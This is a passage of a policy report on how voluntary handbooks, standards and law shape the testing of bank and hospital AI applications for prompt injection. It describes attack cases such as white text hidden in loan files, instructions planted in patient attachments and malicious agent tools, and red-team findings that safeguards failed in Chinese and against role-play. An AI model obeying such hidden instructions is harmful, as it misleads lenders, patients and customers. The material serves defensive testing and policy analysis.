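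The medical cookbook is also less useful to a hospital than its name suggests, because its recipes draw on multiple-choice questions that measure medical knowledge. IMDA advises against using such questions to test an application that helps with medical documentation, and recommends realistic clinical summaries and notes instead. Neither kind of test would show whether a hospital's assistant follows an instruction hidden in a file that a patient attaches.

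Moonshot's cookbook for adversarial prompts uses CyberSecEval, a test set from Meta. IMDA warns in its Starter Kit that firms can't use CyberSecEval's injection prompts unchanged on a complete application, because the test alters the system prompt. The test is better suited to the model alone. For indirect injection, IMDA suggests Microsoft's BIPIA, which hides instructions in material such as web pages and documents. In January 2026 the kit listed BIPIA as available on GitHub rather than in Moonshot.

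A bank can fill these gaps by adding its own dataset. It could pair a loan file containing white text with a list of points that an accurate summary must include, such as the pending court claim. To test its document filter, the bank would have to run the file through the same software that processes customers' uploads.

### How to test for hidden instructions

IMDA's Starter Kit includes a test for indirect injection, which the banks' handbook lacks. The tester lists every outside source the application reads, plants hostile instructions in a few harmless-looking items, and makes ordinary requests that cause the application to read them. The application passes if it treats the planted instructions as information and doesn't follow them.

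The kit also lists measures besides the attack success rate, such as how well an application does its normal job during an attack compared with when there is none. A bank could have the application summarise the same loan file with and without the white text, then compare the summaries. This could reveal an attack that only partly worked, for example if the summary described the cash flow correctly but left out the court claim.

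If an attack succeeds, the tester can examine each part of the system separately. An injection detector that missed the hidden line completely needs to be improved or replaced. If it instead scored the line just below the blocking threshold, the bank could lower the threshold, though this would also block more legitimate documents.

A bank should also count how many legitimate requests the system refuses, because a summariser that rejected every file would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

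The worked example for choosing tests in IMDA's kit repeats a mistake from the Singapore banks' handbook. It suggests that hostile prompts "could be less of a concern" for a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories, because only staff use it. But those histories may include letters and forms from outside the hospital, which could contain hostile prompts. IMDA also recommends a few basic tests even for risks that seem minor, so a hospital that follows the whole kit might still find the problem.

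### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how outside testing works on real applications. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places. The results appeared on 29 May 2025, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

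The AI Verify Foundation's rules made the exercise more realistic than most tests of models. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from a different organisation. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, and reviewing a firm's paperwork didn't count as testing.

According to an AI Verify Foundation brochure, the applications included a bank's internal chatbot, an assistant for money-laundering investigations, a general health adviser and a tool that summarises medical reports. The organisers had good reason to treat these separately from ordinary chatbots, because a clinic can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk can, and each database or other system connected to a model adds another possible point of failure.

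IMDA's Starter Kit describes several of the pilot's attack tests:

| Application | Tester | What the tester did | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's customer chatbot | Prism Eval | Used software that kept revising its attacks in response to the chatbot's replies | Adaptive testing can reach cases that people would struggle to write by hand |
| A manufacturer's internal chatbot | Vulcan | Tried to extract confidential product details in English and Chinese | Some safeguards worked in English but failed in Chinese, and role-play was the most effective attack |
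| CheckMate, a volunteer fact-checking service on WhatsApp | Advai | Combined public test sets with 386 prompts written by people | Public sets gave broad coverage, but finding the service's own weaknesses took tests written for it |

Given the manufacturer's result, a bank, insurer or hospital that serves people in several languages but tests only in English may approve a safeguard that fails for many of them and that an attacker can avoid by switching language. CheckMate's result suggests that a bank would still need its own prompts even if Moonshot added a good set of banking prompts.

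According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation found that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing tests to interpreting the results. Many testers use a second LLM to judge thousands of replies, but IMDA warns that this LLM can be inconsistent and can share the weaknesses of the system it judges. Good test data is also scarce, and writing it may require a doctor or a lawyer.

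The pilot is good evidence that outside testing is feasible, but weak evidence about how safe a typical deployment is. The deployers agreed to take part, so a firm that expected embarrassing results could stay away. The testing firms sell this kind of work, and one aim of the pilot was to build a market for it. IMDA's accounts of the attack tests also leave out the success rates, so a bank can't use the accounts to compare its own system with those tested.

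### CHAI's planned laboratories

Certified laboratories might have given US hospitals a more permanent way to test products than a pilot. CHAI drafted the certification rules with the ANSI National Accreditation Board. According to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, every certified laboratory would have followed the same standards, and the results would have been public. A hospital could then have compared two products without relying on either vendor's account.

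CHAI never settled how the laboratories would work as businesses. Fierce Healthcare reported that at an October 2024 meeting, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

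CHAI abandoned the plan early in 2025, when hospitals asked for help with AI they already used. Anderson recalled that one wealthy hospital group was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a few models.

*CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) had not fully caught up with the change of plan. It used the new name "service provider" but still let "CHAI-certified laboratories" put the logo on their test reports. In June 2025 Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead", though he later called the idea a misstep.

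The closest thing to a working laboratory was CHAI's partnership with BeeKeeperAI, announced in May 2025. Two medical schools supplied de-identified patient data, on which BeeKeeperAI could test different vendors' heart-failure algorithms in a secure environment. Most of CHAI's other partners sell software for managing AI within a hospital rather than independent testing.

Some testing is still available. CHAI's partners offer a voluntary test that health systems can ask developers to take, according to Gizmodo. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease. Other bodies, including the accreditor URAC, have started certification programmes.

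CHAI's laboratories would probably have done little about prompt injection, at least at first. The plans emphasised representative patient data, which helps show whether an algorithm works equally well for different groups but not how an LLM responds to a hostile document. The loss of the commitment to publish comparable results mattered more, because a public system for reporting accuracy could later have added attack tests.

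### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a bank tries 300 hostile prompts on its chatbot and none succeeds. The true attack success rate could still be above zero, because the bank may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

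If the true rate were above 1 per cent, more than 95 per cent of such tests would have produced at least one success. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but it can't rule out a rate just below that.

A rate of 1 per cent is a serious problem if attackers can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

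1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The next table repeats the calculation for tests of different sizes. The last two columns are worst cases, and the true rates could be much lower.

| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | More than 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 17% |
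| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are reasonable for finding common faults, but far too small to show that an attack rarely succeeds. The kit also estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63 per cent.

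The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment. A loan applicant may be able to upload only a few files before someone becomes suspicious. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 5 per cent. One person might send a public chatbot thousands of messages overnight. Limiting the number of messages would reduce the attacker's chances without changing the model.

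Scoring errors weaken the bound further. If the LLM that judges the replies detects only half of the successful attacks, a result of 0 in 300 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. People need to check a sample of the replies the judge marked as safe.

Many prompts in a test may also be closely related, so they aren't independent. In one of the pilot's tests, the testing firm AIDX started from 68 questions about sensitive subjects, had LLMs turn them into 680 hostile prompts, and applied ten attack techniques. If all 680 had failed, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.4 per cent. But if the versions of each question tended to succeed or fail together, the test would be closer to 68 independent attempts, with a bound of about 4 per cent.

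### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which picks prompts at random from the bank's list. An attacker can instead read each refusal, work out what caused it and change the next attempt accordingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's first attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. If that chance stays the same, the attacker has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the attacker learns from each refusal, so that each attempt's chance is 0.01 percentage points higher than the last, the overall chance rises to about 40 per cent. A test of 300 unrelated prompts, each with the original 0.01 per cent chance, would almost certainly find nothing.

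Attackers can also share what they learn. If only one wording in 1,000 gets past a bank's filter, but it works every time, a test of 300 random wordings has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Once somebody finds that wording and posts it online, anyone who copies it will get past the filter.

Developers may also train a filter on the prompts in a public test set, or on very similar ones. The filter will then do better in the test than against a new attack. A bank can reduce this effect by keeping some of its test prompts secret from the people who build the system.

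Fixed test sets are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and they show whether an update has brought back an old weakness. IMDA recommends them for known attacks and red teaming for unexpected ones. It also describes automated methods in which one LLM attacks another, scores the replies and rewrites its prompts until an attack succeeds. Prism Eval tested the airport chatbot this way.

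An adaptive test should report how much effort it took to get an unsafe reply, rather than a pass rate. IMDA's list of measures includes the number of prompts or turns before the first unsafe reply. For a bank, "the testers needed 4,000 attempts and two weeks" is more informative than "99 per cent of prompts failed", because it gives some idea of how hard a real attack would be.

### The Consumer Reports standard

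Consumer Reports wrote its standard for financial products that people use directly. The threats it covers include prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt and leaks of training data. A company that tested its chatbot only for offensive language would not meet the standard, but it could more easily defend that choice under the Singapore banks' handbook.

The Consumer Reports standard is also firmer on openness, as it calls for companies to publish summaries of their security audits so that customers can read them without making a formal request. High-value or irreversible transactions need explicit confirmation from the customer in several steps. Where several AI agents work together, the company should test whether one can gain extra privileges or change another's goals.

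The standard doesn't specify how many attacks a company should try, what result is good enough or what should trigger a new test. It requires the product to identify and reject malicious prompts before harm occurs. Read literally, this allows no failures, and no current LLM can guarantee that. Without a required number of attacks, a company could claim to meet the requirement after blocking 20 malicious prompts, and a customer would have trouble proving otherwise.

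The reference to "known" threats is another limit. It gives testers a clear starting point in OWASP's list, but a company could test only last year's version of each attack.

### What a usable requirement would specify

A test requirement is usable if two competent testers would understand it roughly the same way. It has to specify how hard the testers must try, what counts as passing, when the firm must repeat the test and who receives the results. The example below is for the loan summariser, and its figures are illustrative.

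| Element | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker effort | "Conduct adversarial testing" | Two testers who didn't build the system spend ten days on it. They plant instructions in loan files, see each summary and may change their approach. They also run a fixed set of 300 files. |
| Threshold | "Ensure adequate robustness" | No planted instruction changes a lending recommendation. At most 1% of the fixed set causes any other error, and the system wrongly rejects at most 2% of honest files. |
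| Retest trigger | "Test periodically" | The bank repeats the test after any change to the model, system prompt, filters or document sources, after a relevant new attack becomes public, and at least every six months. |
| Disclosure | "Document the results" | The supervisor receives the full report. Customers can read the date, the version, the testers' effort and the number of successful attacks. |

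Attacker effort is the most important figure, because the others are hard to interpret without it. The requirement should also specify what the testers know. Testers who have the system prompt and a description of the filters can find weaknesses faster, and a good result against them is more convincing. Real attackers may get the same information from a leak or a former employee.

The pass mark should depend on the harm a failure could cause. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent safe replies, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe replies and still pass. IMDA defends this as realistic, since most users of a government chatbot are harmless and no application can resist every creative attack. But even one failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation, whatever the overall score. A bank could pass a mortgage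 chatbot that writes the occasional silly poem, but fail it for a single unauthorised payment.

The easiest way to meet a zero threshold is to test less. A bank that tries ten attacks is more likely to report no successes than one that tries 10,000. This is another reason to set the testers' effort in advance. IMDA allows firms to adjust a threshold after seeing the results, but only with evidence and a written explanation.

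Retesting should be the easiest part to automate, since Moonshot can rerun a fixed set of tests after every update. Changes that a supplier makes to its model without telling the bank are harder to deal with. The contract could require notice, and the bank could run a small set of tests every day to look for sudden changes in behaviour. Adaptive tests are too expensive to run daily, so the bank might save them for major changes and the six-month deadline.

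Small firms can fairly object to the cost of testing. When many banks buy the same chatbot, a pooled audit could reduce that cost by letting them share one thorough test of the product. Each bank would then only have to test its own documents, tools and permissions.

A report that includes a working attack would help criminals, so the bank can give the exact prompts to its supplier and supervisor and publish only the numbers. It should still say how the testers got those numbers. "No successes in 300 attempts" is modest evidence if the attempts came from a public list, and much better if skilled testers spent two weeks adapting them to the bank's defences.

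## What gives a voluntary handbook force?

Nobody can fine a firm simply for ignoring the Singapore banks' handbook or the other industry texts. A handbook gains force when someone with power over a firm, such as a supervisor, a large customer, an auditor or a judge, starts to use it. It may then become a de facto standard, which no law requires but firms follow because such people expect them to. Most of the good examples come from outside AI.

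| Route | Older case | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor adopts or cites the text | British money-laundering guidance written by trade associations | MAS's guidelines and the MindForge handbook |
| A contract requires it | The card industry's security standard | Morgan Stanley gave vendors requirements from a FINOS draft |
| Auditors measure against it | The COSO framework for financial controls | HITRUST's AI security requirements, which cover prompt injection |
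| Accreditation depends on it | Medicare's acceptance of accredited hospitals | None known, as the Joint Commission's AI certificate is voluntary |
| A court treats it as evidence of reasonable care | *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965) | None known |
| A statute protects firms that follow it | Ohio's data protection law of 2018 | A Texas AI law that names a NIST profile, with no known court test |

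### The MAS guidelines

Singapore has gone furthest in connecting an industry text to a supervisor's expectations. MAS proposed its Guidelines on AI Risk Management in November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and to all forms of AI. According to Xinhua, the four key expectations are that firms oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. The board and senior managers are responsible for oversight. Tan reports that they should also set the firm's risk appetite, policies and procedures.

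Firms can implement the guidelines in phases. The dates below come from Tan and Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | MAS opens its consultation |
| 31 January 2026 | The consultation closes |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS releases the MindForge *Operationalisation Handbook* |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems |
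| 7 October 2028 | Firms should meet Sections 5 and 6, on life-cycle controls and capabilities |

The draft proposed a single transition period of 12 months, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The final version allows 24 months for life-cycle controls, which would include most protection against prompt injection. For a year, MAS will therefore expect a bank to have someone accountable for its loan summariser, but not yet to have the full set of controls on it. The bank's existing duties on technology risk still apply.

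A firm that departs from MAS guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for that alone, but MAS may consider the departure when it assesses how risky the firm is. A worse assessment can bring closer supervision, so most banks treat guidelines as close to compulsory. MAS can also turn guidelines into law. In 2019 it put key parts of its technology risk guidelines, such as prompt security updates and multi-factor authentication, into a legally binding notice on cyber hygiene.

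The MindForge handbook is one step further from the law. MAS said, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that the handbook's four parts were aligned with the proposed guidelines, and the match is close. MAS's announcement of the consultation, in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), listed the draft's subjects as oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls, and capabilities. A compliance officer can find advice in the handbook that corresponds to an expectation in the guidelines.

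Linklaters says the shorter executive handbook is meant to accompany the proposed guidelines and support their implementation. Rajah & Tann Asia calls both handbooks "companion guides" that will change in line with MAS's guidelines. The handbooks therefore get their authority from MAS, because MAS sets the expectations and the consortium revises its advice to fit them.

None of these descriptions obliges a bank to follow the handbook. But a bank that chose another method would probably have to explain it to an examiner, while one that followed the handbook could point to a text MAS had helped to produce. That difference may be enough to make the handbook a de facto standard by 2028.

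MAS's name on a document doesn't by itself give the document force. MAS also co-published SAFR, the design for checking an agent's actions. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes SAFR as an industry-developed framework. It is explicitly not a supervisory expectation, so a bank that ignores it has less to explain.

### What the industry asked MAS to change

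Financial firms saw early on that optional guidance can come to be treated as mandatory. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia, asked whether MAS planned an optional template to help firms decide which uses of AI belong in their inventories. Its members had "mixed levels of support" for the idea because they feared the template would become "a prescriptive tool". They still wanted MAS to involve the industry early if it went ahead.

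The rest of the response mostly asked for lighter requirements. Global Trading's *MAS’s AI proposals “overly broad”, industry says* reported the complaint that the draft would apply full governance to low-impact internal tools. ASIFMA opposed a compulsory new AI risk committee because most firms already have committees that could do the work. It wanted full inventory records only for higher-risk uses. It also warned that prescriptive rules could soon become obsolete, and thought the draft still relied on assumptions from older machine learning despite its references to agents.

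Several of these points are fair. For example, a second committee with the same members wouldn't make a chatbot safer. But ASIFMA's way of sorting tools by risk has the same weakness as the handbooks' scoring systems. ASIFMA gave IT helpdesk bots and contract-review tools as examples of internal uses that deserve minimal obligations. A contract-review tool reads documents the other side wrote, so it is an obvious target for hidden instructions.

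ASIFMA also asked MAS to limit the guidelines to AI that a firm buys, and to leave out AI that suppliers use to deliver other services. MAS seems to have taken a broader view. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), firms are accountable for AI used in services delivered to them, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. If a bank's document-scanning contractor adds an LLM without telling the bank, the bank still shares responsibility for the result. The bank will need contracts that require the contractor to disclose such changes, which gives the guidelines some influence over companies that MAS doesn't supervise.

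The draft was still fairly flexible by international standards. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters considered it generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but expected its detailed controls to require major compliance work.

In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on cyber and technology risks from the most advanced AI models, Tan reports. It could take up the security work that the banks' handbook left to other committees, although its main concern is stronger attackers rather than white text in loan files.

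### A trade association's text with legal weight

Legislation can give a voluntary handbook more force, as it does in Britain for guidance on money laundering. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, which consists of financial trade associations, writes guidance on how firms should check their customers, and the Treasury approves it. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a court deciding whether a firm has committed an offence must consider whether the firm followed such approved guidance. A firm may depart from the guidance but would be wise to record a good reason.

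None of the AI handbooks has that status. To gain it, a handbook would need a government department to read the industry's draft and take some responsibility for approving it. That review might also expose gaps before publication. Approval is less useful if the attacks have changed by the time it is given.

### Contracts and the card industry

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the best-known example of private security rules that bind firms through contracts. Its first version appeared in December 2004. Two years later, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it. The standard applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data, including supermarkets and insurers that take premiums by card.

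The council writes the standard but the card networks enforce it, through a chain of agreements:

1. A network's rules bind the banks that process card payments for merchants.
2. Each of those banks requires its merchants to comply, and to repay any charges the network imposes because of them.
3. The largest merchants go through a detailed annual assessment, while most small ones complete a questionnaire.
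4. After a theft of card data, the network can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the merchant.

The restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, for example, discovered in 2014 that thieves had taken about 60,000 card numbers. Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor roughly $1.9 million. No statute or regulator was involved in the charge, but the chain's contract required it to repay the processor. The chain claimed on its cyber insurance, and in 2016 a federal court in Arizona sided with the insurer, partly because the policy excluded liabilities the chain had accepted by contract.

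AI handbooks lack most of what makes this system work. The card networks control access to something merchants can't easily do without, while the Association of Banks in Singapore has no such control over a member that skips its red teaming. In many AI contracts, the vendor also has more bargaining power than the buyer. A small insurer that buys a model from Google or Microsoft has little chance of imposing terms. A group of large banks might do better, and Morgan Stanley has already passed requirements from a FINOS draft to its vendors.

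Losses are harder to trace as well. When criminals use stolen cards, the networks can look for a shop where all the cardholders paid. A loan that a bank refused because of a manipulated summary leaves no such pattern, and the applicant may never complain.

PCI DSS requires firms to protect the software they write against injection attacks, including SQL injection. An assessor can check for SQL injection defences by confirming that programmers used parameterised queries. Language-model prompts have no equivalent of parameterised queries, so an assessor could confirm that a bank has a filter for prompt injection but not that the filter prevents it.

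The comparison fits somewhat better for AI agents that make card payments, because card networks could refuse payments from any agent that doesn't use restricted credentials, such as the tokens in Mastercard's Singapore demonstration.

Even companies certified under a well-enforced standard can be less secure than they seem. The retailer Target was certified under PCI DSS in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. Within about three months, thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from the company.

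### Auditors and accreditors

A framework can also become binding because auditors need something to measure against. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, US law required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission told managers to use a suitable, recognised framework instead of writing its own list of controls. It accepted one that COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, had published in 1992. Auditors use the same framework as the company's managers, so a voluntary text became the normal basis for a compulsory audit.

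The regulator required the body behind the framework to follow due process, including wide distribution of the text for public comment. An AI handbook drafted by invited members without public consultation would be unlikely to meet that requirement. FINOS might meet it more easily, since anyone can read and comment on its drafts.

HITRUST's certification already provides something like an audit for AI. No general law requires hospitals or banks to get it, but customers may insist on it, as many businesses already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report.

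Accreditation can have more force when public money depends on it. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it treated hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission as meeting most of the programme's conditions. Hospitals can use another accreditor or a state inspection instead, but they need some form of approval to receive Medicare payments. Because few hospitals could manage without those payments, the Joint Commission's private manual gained much of the force of a federal rule.

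A hospital can decline to apply for the Joint Commission's AI certification and keep both its accreditation and its Medicare income. If the Joint Commission moved its AI guidance into the accreditation standards, hospitals would take it far more seriously. They would mostly be taking on governance duties, though, because the guidance doesn't mention prompt injection.

### Handbooks in court

An injured person who sues for negligence in the United States must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. An industry handbook can help either side prove what reasonable care involves.

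A voluntary standard can gain force when a court allows it as evidence, as in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*. In 1960 an 18-year-old broke his leg playing football and was given a badly fitted cast at an Illinois hospital. He later lost part of the leg. The state's supreme court let the jury consider private accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws. The jury could use these texts to help decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but the texts didn't settle what care the hospital owed.

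A lawyer for the patient on blood thinners, whose food diary contained a hidden instruction, could use the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide in much the same way. Because the guide names indirect prompt injection, the hospital could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the attack. Its position would be worse if it had copied the guide's controls into its own policy and then ignored them. Unfortunately, using voluntary texts as evidence gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise hospitals against adopting demanding ones.

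Following the industry's normal practice doesn't guarantee a defence, because courts treat custom as evidence of what care is due but make the decision themselves. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, the captains would have received the weather forecasts and could have taken shelter, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, since a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

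Hand later put the idea into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a tool that checks patients' attachments for hidden text costs a hospital $40,000 a year and would remove a 2 per cent annual chance of a $5 million injury. The expected loss is $100,000, so leaving the tool out looks negligent even if no handbook mentions it. If the tool catches only a quarter of attacks, the benefit falls to $25,000 and the answer changes. Courts rarely have figures this neat, but the example shows why test results would matter in a lawsuit.

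Custom carries more weight in medical malpractice, where many states judge doctors largely by what their profession normally does. A widely followed handbook could therefore protect a doctor more than it would protect a bank. But a hospital's choice of software may count as the hospital's own responsibility, the kind at issue in *Darling*, and custom is less likely to decide those cases.

US law has a more specific test for payments. When a thief sends money from a business account, the bank can often leave the loss with the customer if it followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure that both had agreed to. To decide whether a procedure qualifies, judges must consider several factors, including the procedures that similar banks and customers generally use.

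Courts applying the test of commercial reasonableness reached opposite results in two cases on stolen login details. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took more than $588,000 from a builder's account. The bank's software had scored the payments as high-risk, but nobody acted on the scores. An appeals court found the procedure commercially unreasonable, partly because other banks had better checks. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a thief took $440,000, but the bank won. It had offered to require a second employee's approval for each payment, and the customer had declined. Both courts consulted guidance from federal banking regulators.

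Banks should worry about *Patco* if they plan to let an agent's suspicious payments go through and only flag them for later monitoring, which is one of the options in SAFR. It is unsettled how the test applies to a payment proposed by an AI agent. If the customer authorised the agent to pay suppliers, the bank may argue that even a payment prompted by a hidden instruction was authorised, and that its security procedure is therefore irrelevant.

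No known judgment uses an AI handbook as evidence of reasonable care. The closest well-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It didn't need an industry standard to reach that finding, and the case involved an ordinary error rather than an attack.

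### Statutes that reward compliance

A court can find a company negligent even if it followed a weak industry standard, but a legislature can make compliance a defence. In 2018, Ohio gave companies sued over data breaches a defence to certain claims if their written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The law lists several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and PCI DSS, which must be combined with another framework. When a framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

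This defence might already cover a chatbot that leaks customers' personal data after a prompt injection, because the law applies to data breaches regardless of the technology involved. It wouldn't cover a harmful medical reply or a distorted loan summary if no personal data was exposed.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The Act gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through red teaming or certain other methods. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. The Cyber Risk Institute's framework adapts NIST's work to finance, so a bank could argue that this framework qualifies.

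The Texas defence would rarely help after an injection attack, however, because the law mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A bank that paid a thief because of a hidden line in an invoice probably hasn't broken it. The credit for red teaming is the more useful idea because it rewards a company for looking for problems as well as for having the right documents.

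### Competition law

The more force a standard has, the more its writers can hurt a competitor by writing it unfairly. The leading US case, *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), concerned pipes that protect electrical wiring. A private association wrote a model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. Before the association's 1980 vote on allowing plastic pipe, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

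A plastic-pipe maker sued Allied Tube and won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which US antitrust law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose members had economic reasons to restrain competition. Standard setting remains lawful when it is based on expert judgement and its procedures prevent members with a financial interest from biasing it.

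The association can be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with links to one manufacturer used the society's authority to suggest that a competitor's safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society hadn't approved their plan.

A handbook would raise similar concerns if cloud companies on a drafting group wrote a control that only their products could meet. Requiring every bank to use a particular vendor's injection filter would be risky, and harder to defend than requiring the filter to pass a published test. Federal officials called CHAI a possible "cartel", but CHAI dropped its laboratories before any court had to decide whether they restrained competition.

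Under EU guidance, a standard is generally safe from challenge under competition law if anyone in the market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, firms get access on fair terms, and nobody is obliged to comply. A trade association that forced its members to follow its handbook would not meet the last condition and would have to justify the standard's effects in more detail. It is legally easier for a supervisor such as MAS to compel compliance.

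### A shield for firms or a higher floor

Critics of handbooks fear that firms will write themselves an easy standard and then cite it in their own defense. Supporters reply that a written standard improves the weakest practice, because firms that did nothing before can now be measured against it. Both can be true of the same text. The guidance in the two bank-payment cases helped a customer in one and a bank in the other, depending on what each bank had done.

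A defence based on following a handbook is most worrying when the decision-maker can't question whether the handbook is adequate. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge can decide that the whole banking industry should have screened uploaded files. Under a defence like Ohio's, the parties argue instead about whether the company conformed to the framework. If a state gave the US financial framework that status, a bank might defend itself with records of supplier reviews that didn't cover hidden instructions. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring recent results from attack tests as well as conformity.

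The main argument for a higher floor is that published guidance lets firms learn about the risks. FS-ISAC described indirect prompt injection to financial firms in February 2024, and FINOS gives an example of hidden instructions in an uploaded document. A US bank that deploys a document reader in late 2026 would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known about this risk. The argument holds even if the bank never adopted either text and neither text sets a demanding standard.

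For now, AI handbooks seem more likely to set a minimum standard for firms than to give legal protection to those that follow them, because almost no law offers that protection. No public comparison exists of attack losses at firms that follow the handbooks and firms that don't, so the size of the effect is unknown. It will also differ between firms. A large Singapore bank expects MAS to ask about its controls, while a small US clinic may not learn of the coordinating council's guide until a patient's lawyer mentions it.

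## Do the requirements lag behind known attacks?

Most of the handbooks lag behind known attacks, some by much longer than others. Security specialists in finance named some attacks within about a year of their first public description, while committees on data and governance took several years or still haven't named them. Testing requirements lag the most, because few handbooks tell a firm to try a known attack on its own system and none is known to set a pass mark.

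### Four ways to measure a lag

A handbook can name an attack long before it asks anyone to do something about it, so one figure per document would be misleading. Each lag here starts in the month when somebody first described a class of attack in public:

lag = month of the handbook's step − month of the first public description

The table applies this to indirect prompt injection and the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide for hospitals.

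| Lag | It ends when the handbook... | Result for the hospital guide |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | names or clearly describes the attack | 40 months |
| Control | tells firms to adopt a measure against it | 40 months |
| Test | tells firms to try the attack on their own systems | Still open after 46 months, because the guide only recommends this |
| Effect | reaches a date from which someone expects firms to comply | No date, because each hospital decides whether to adopt the guide |

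When a voluntary text "requires" something, only firms that adopt the text have to do it. Lags that are still open are counted up to December 2026.

Measuring the lag from September 2022, when the first of these attacks became public, is a strict test. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and few banks had a language model to attack. A committee that waited a year to see whether the problem was serious wasn't necessarily careless.

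### When the attacks became public

| Attack | First public description | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its name |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues described it in *Not What You've Signed Up For* |
| Automated jailbreaks | July 2023 | Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could produce them in quantity |
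| Attacks on agents' tools and memory | April 2025 | The security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool could mislead an agent connected to it |

Some of these dates are debatable. The security company Preamble says it privately reported direct injection to OpenAI in May 2022, but handbook authors couldn't have known that. Automated attacks on simpler language software go back to 2017, and researchers showed in July 2023 that such attacks worked on modern chatbots.

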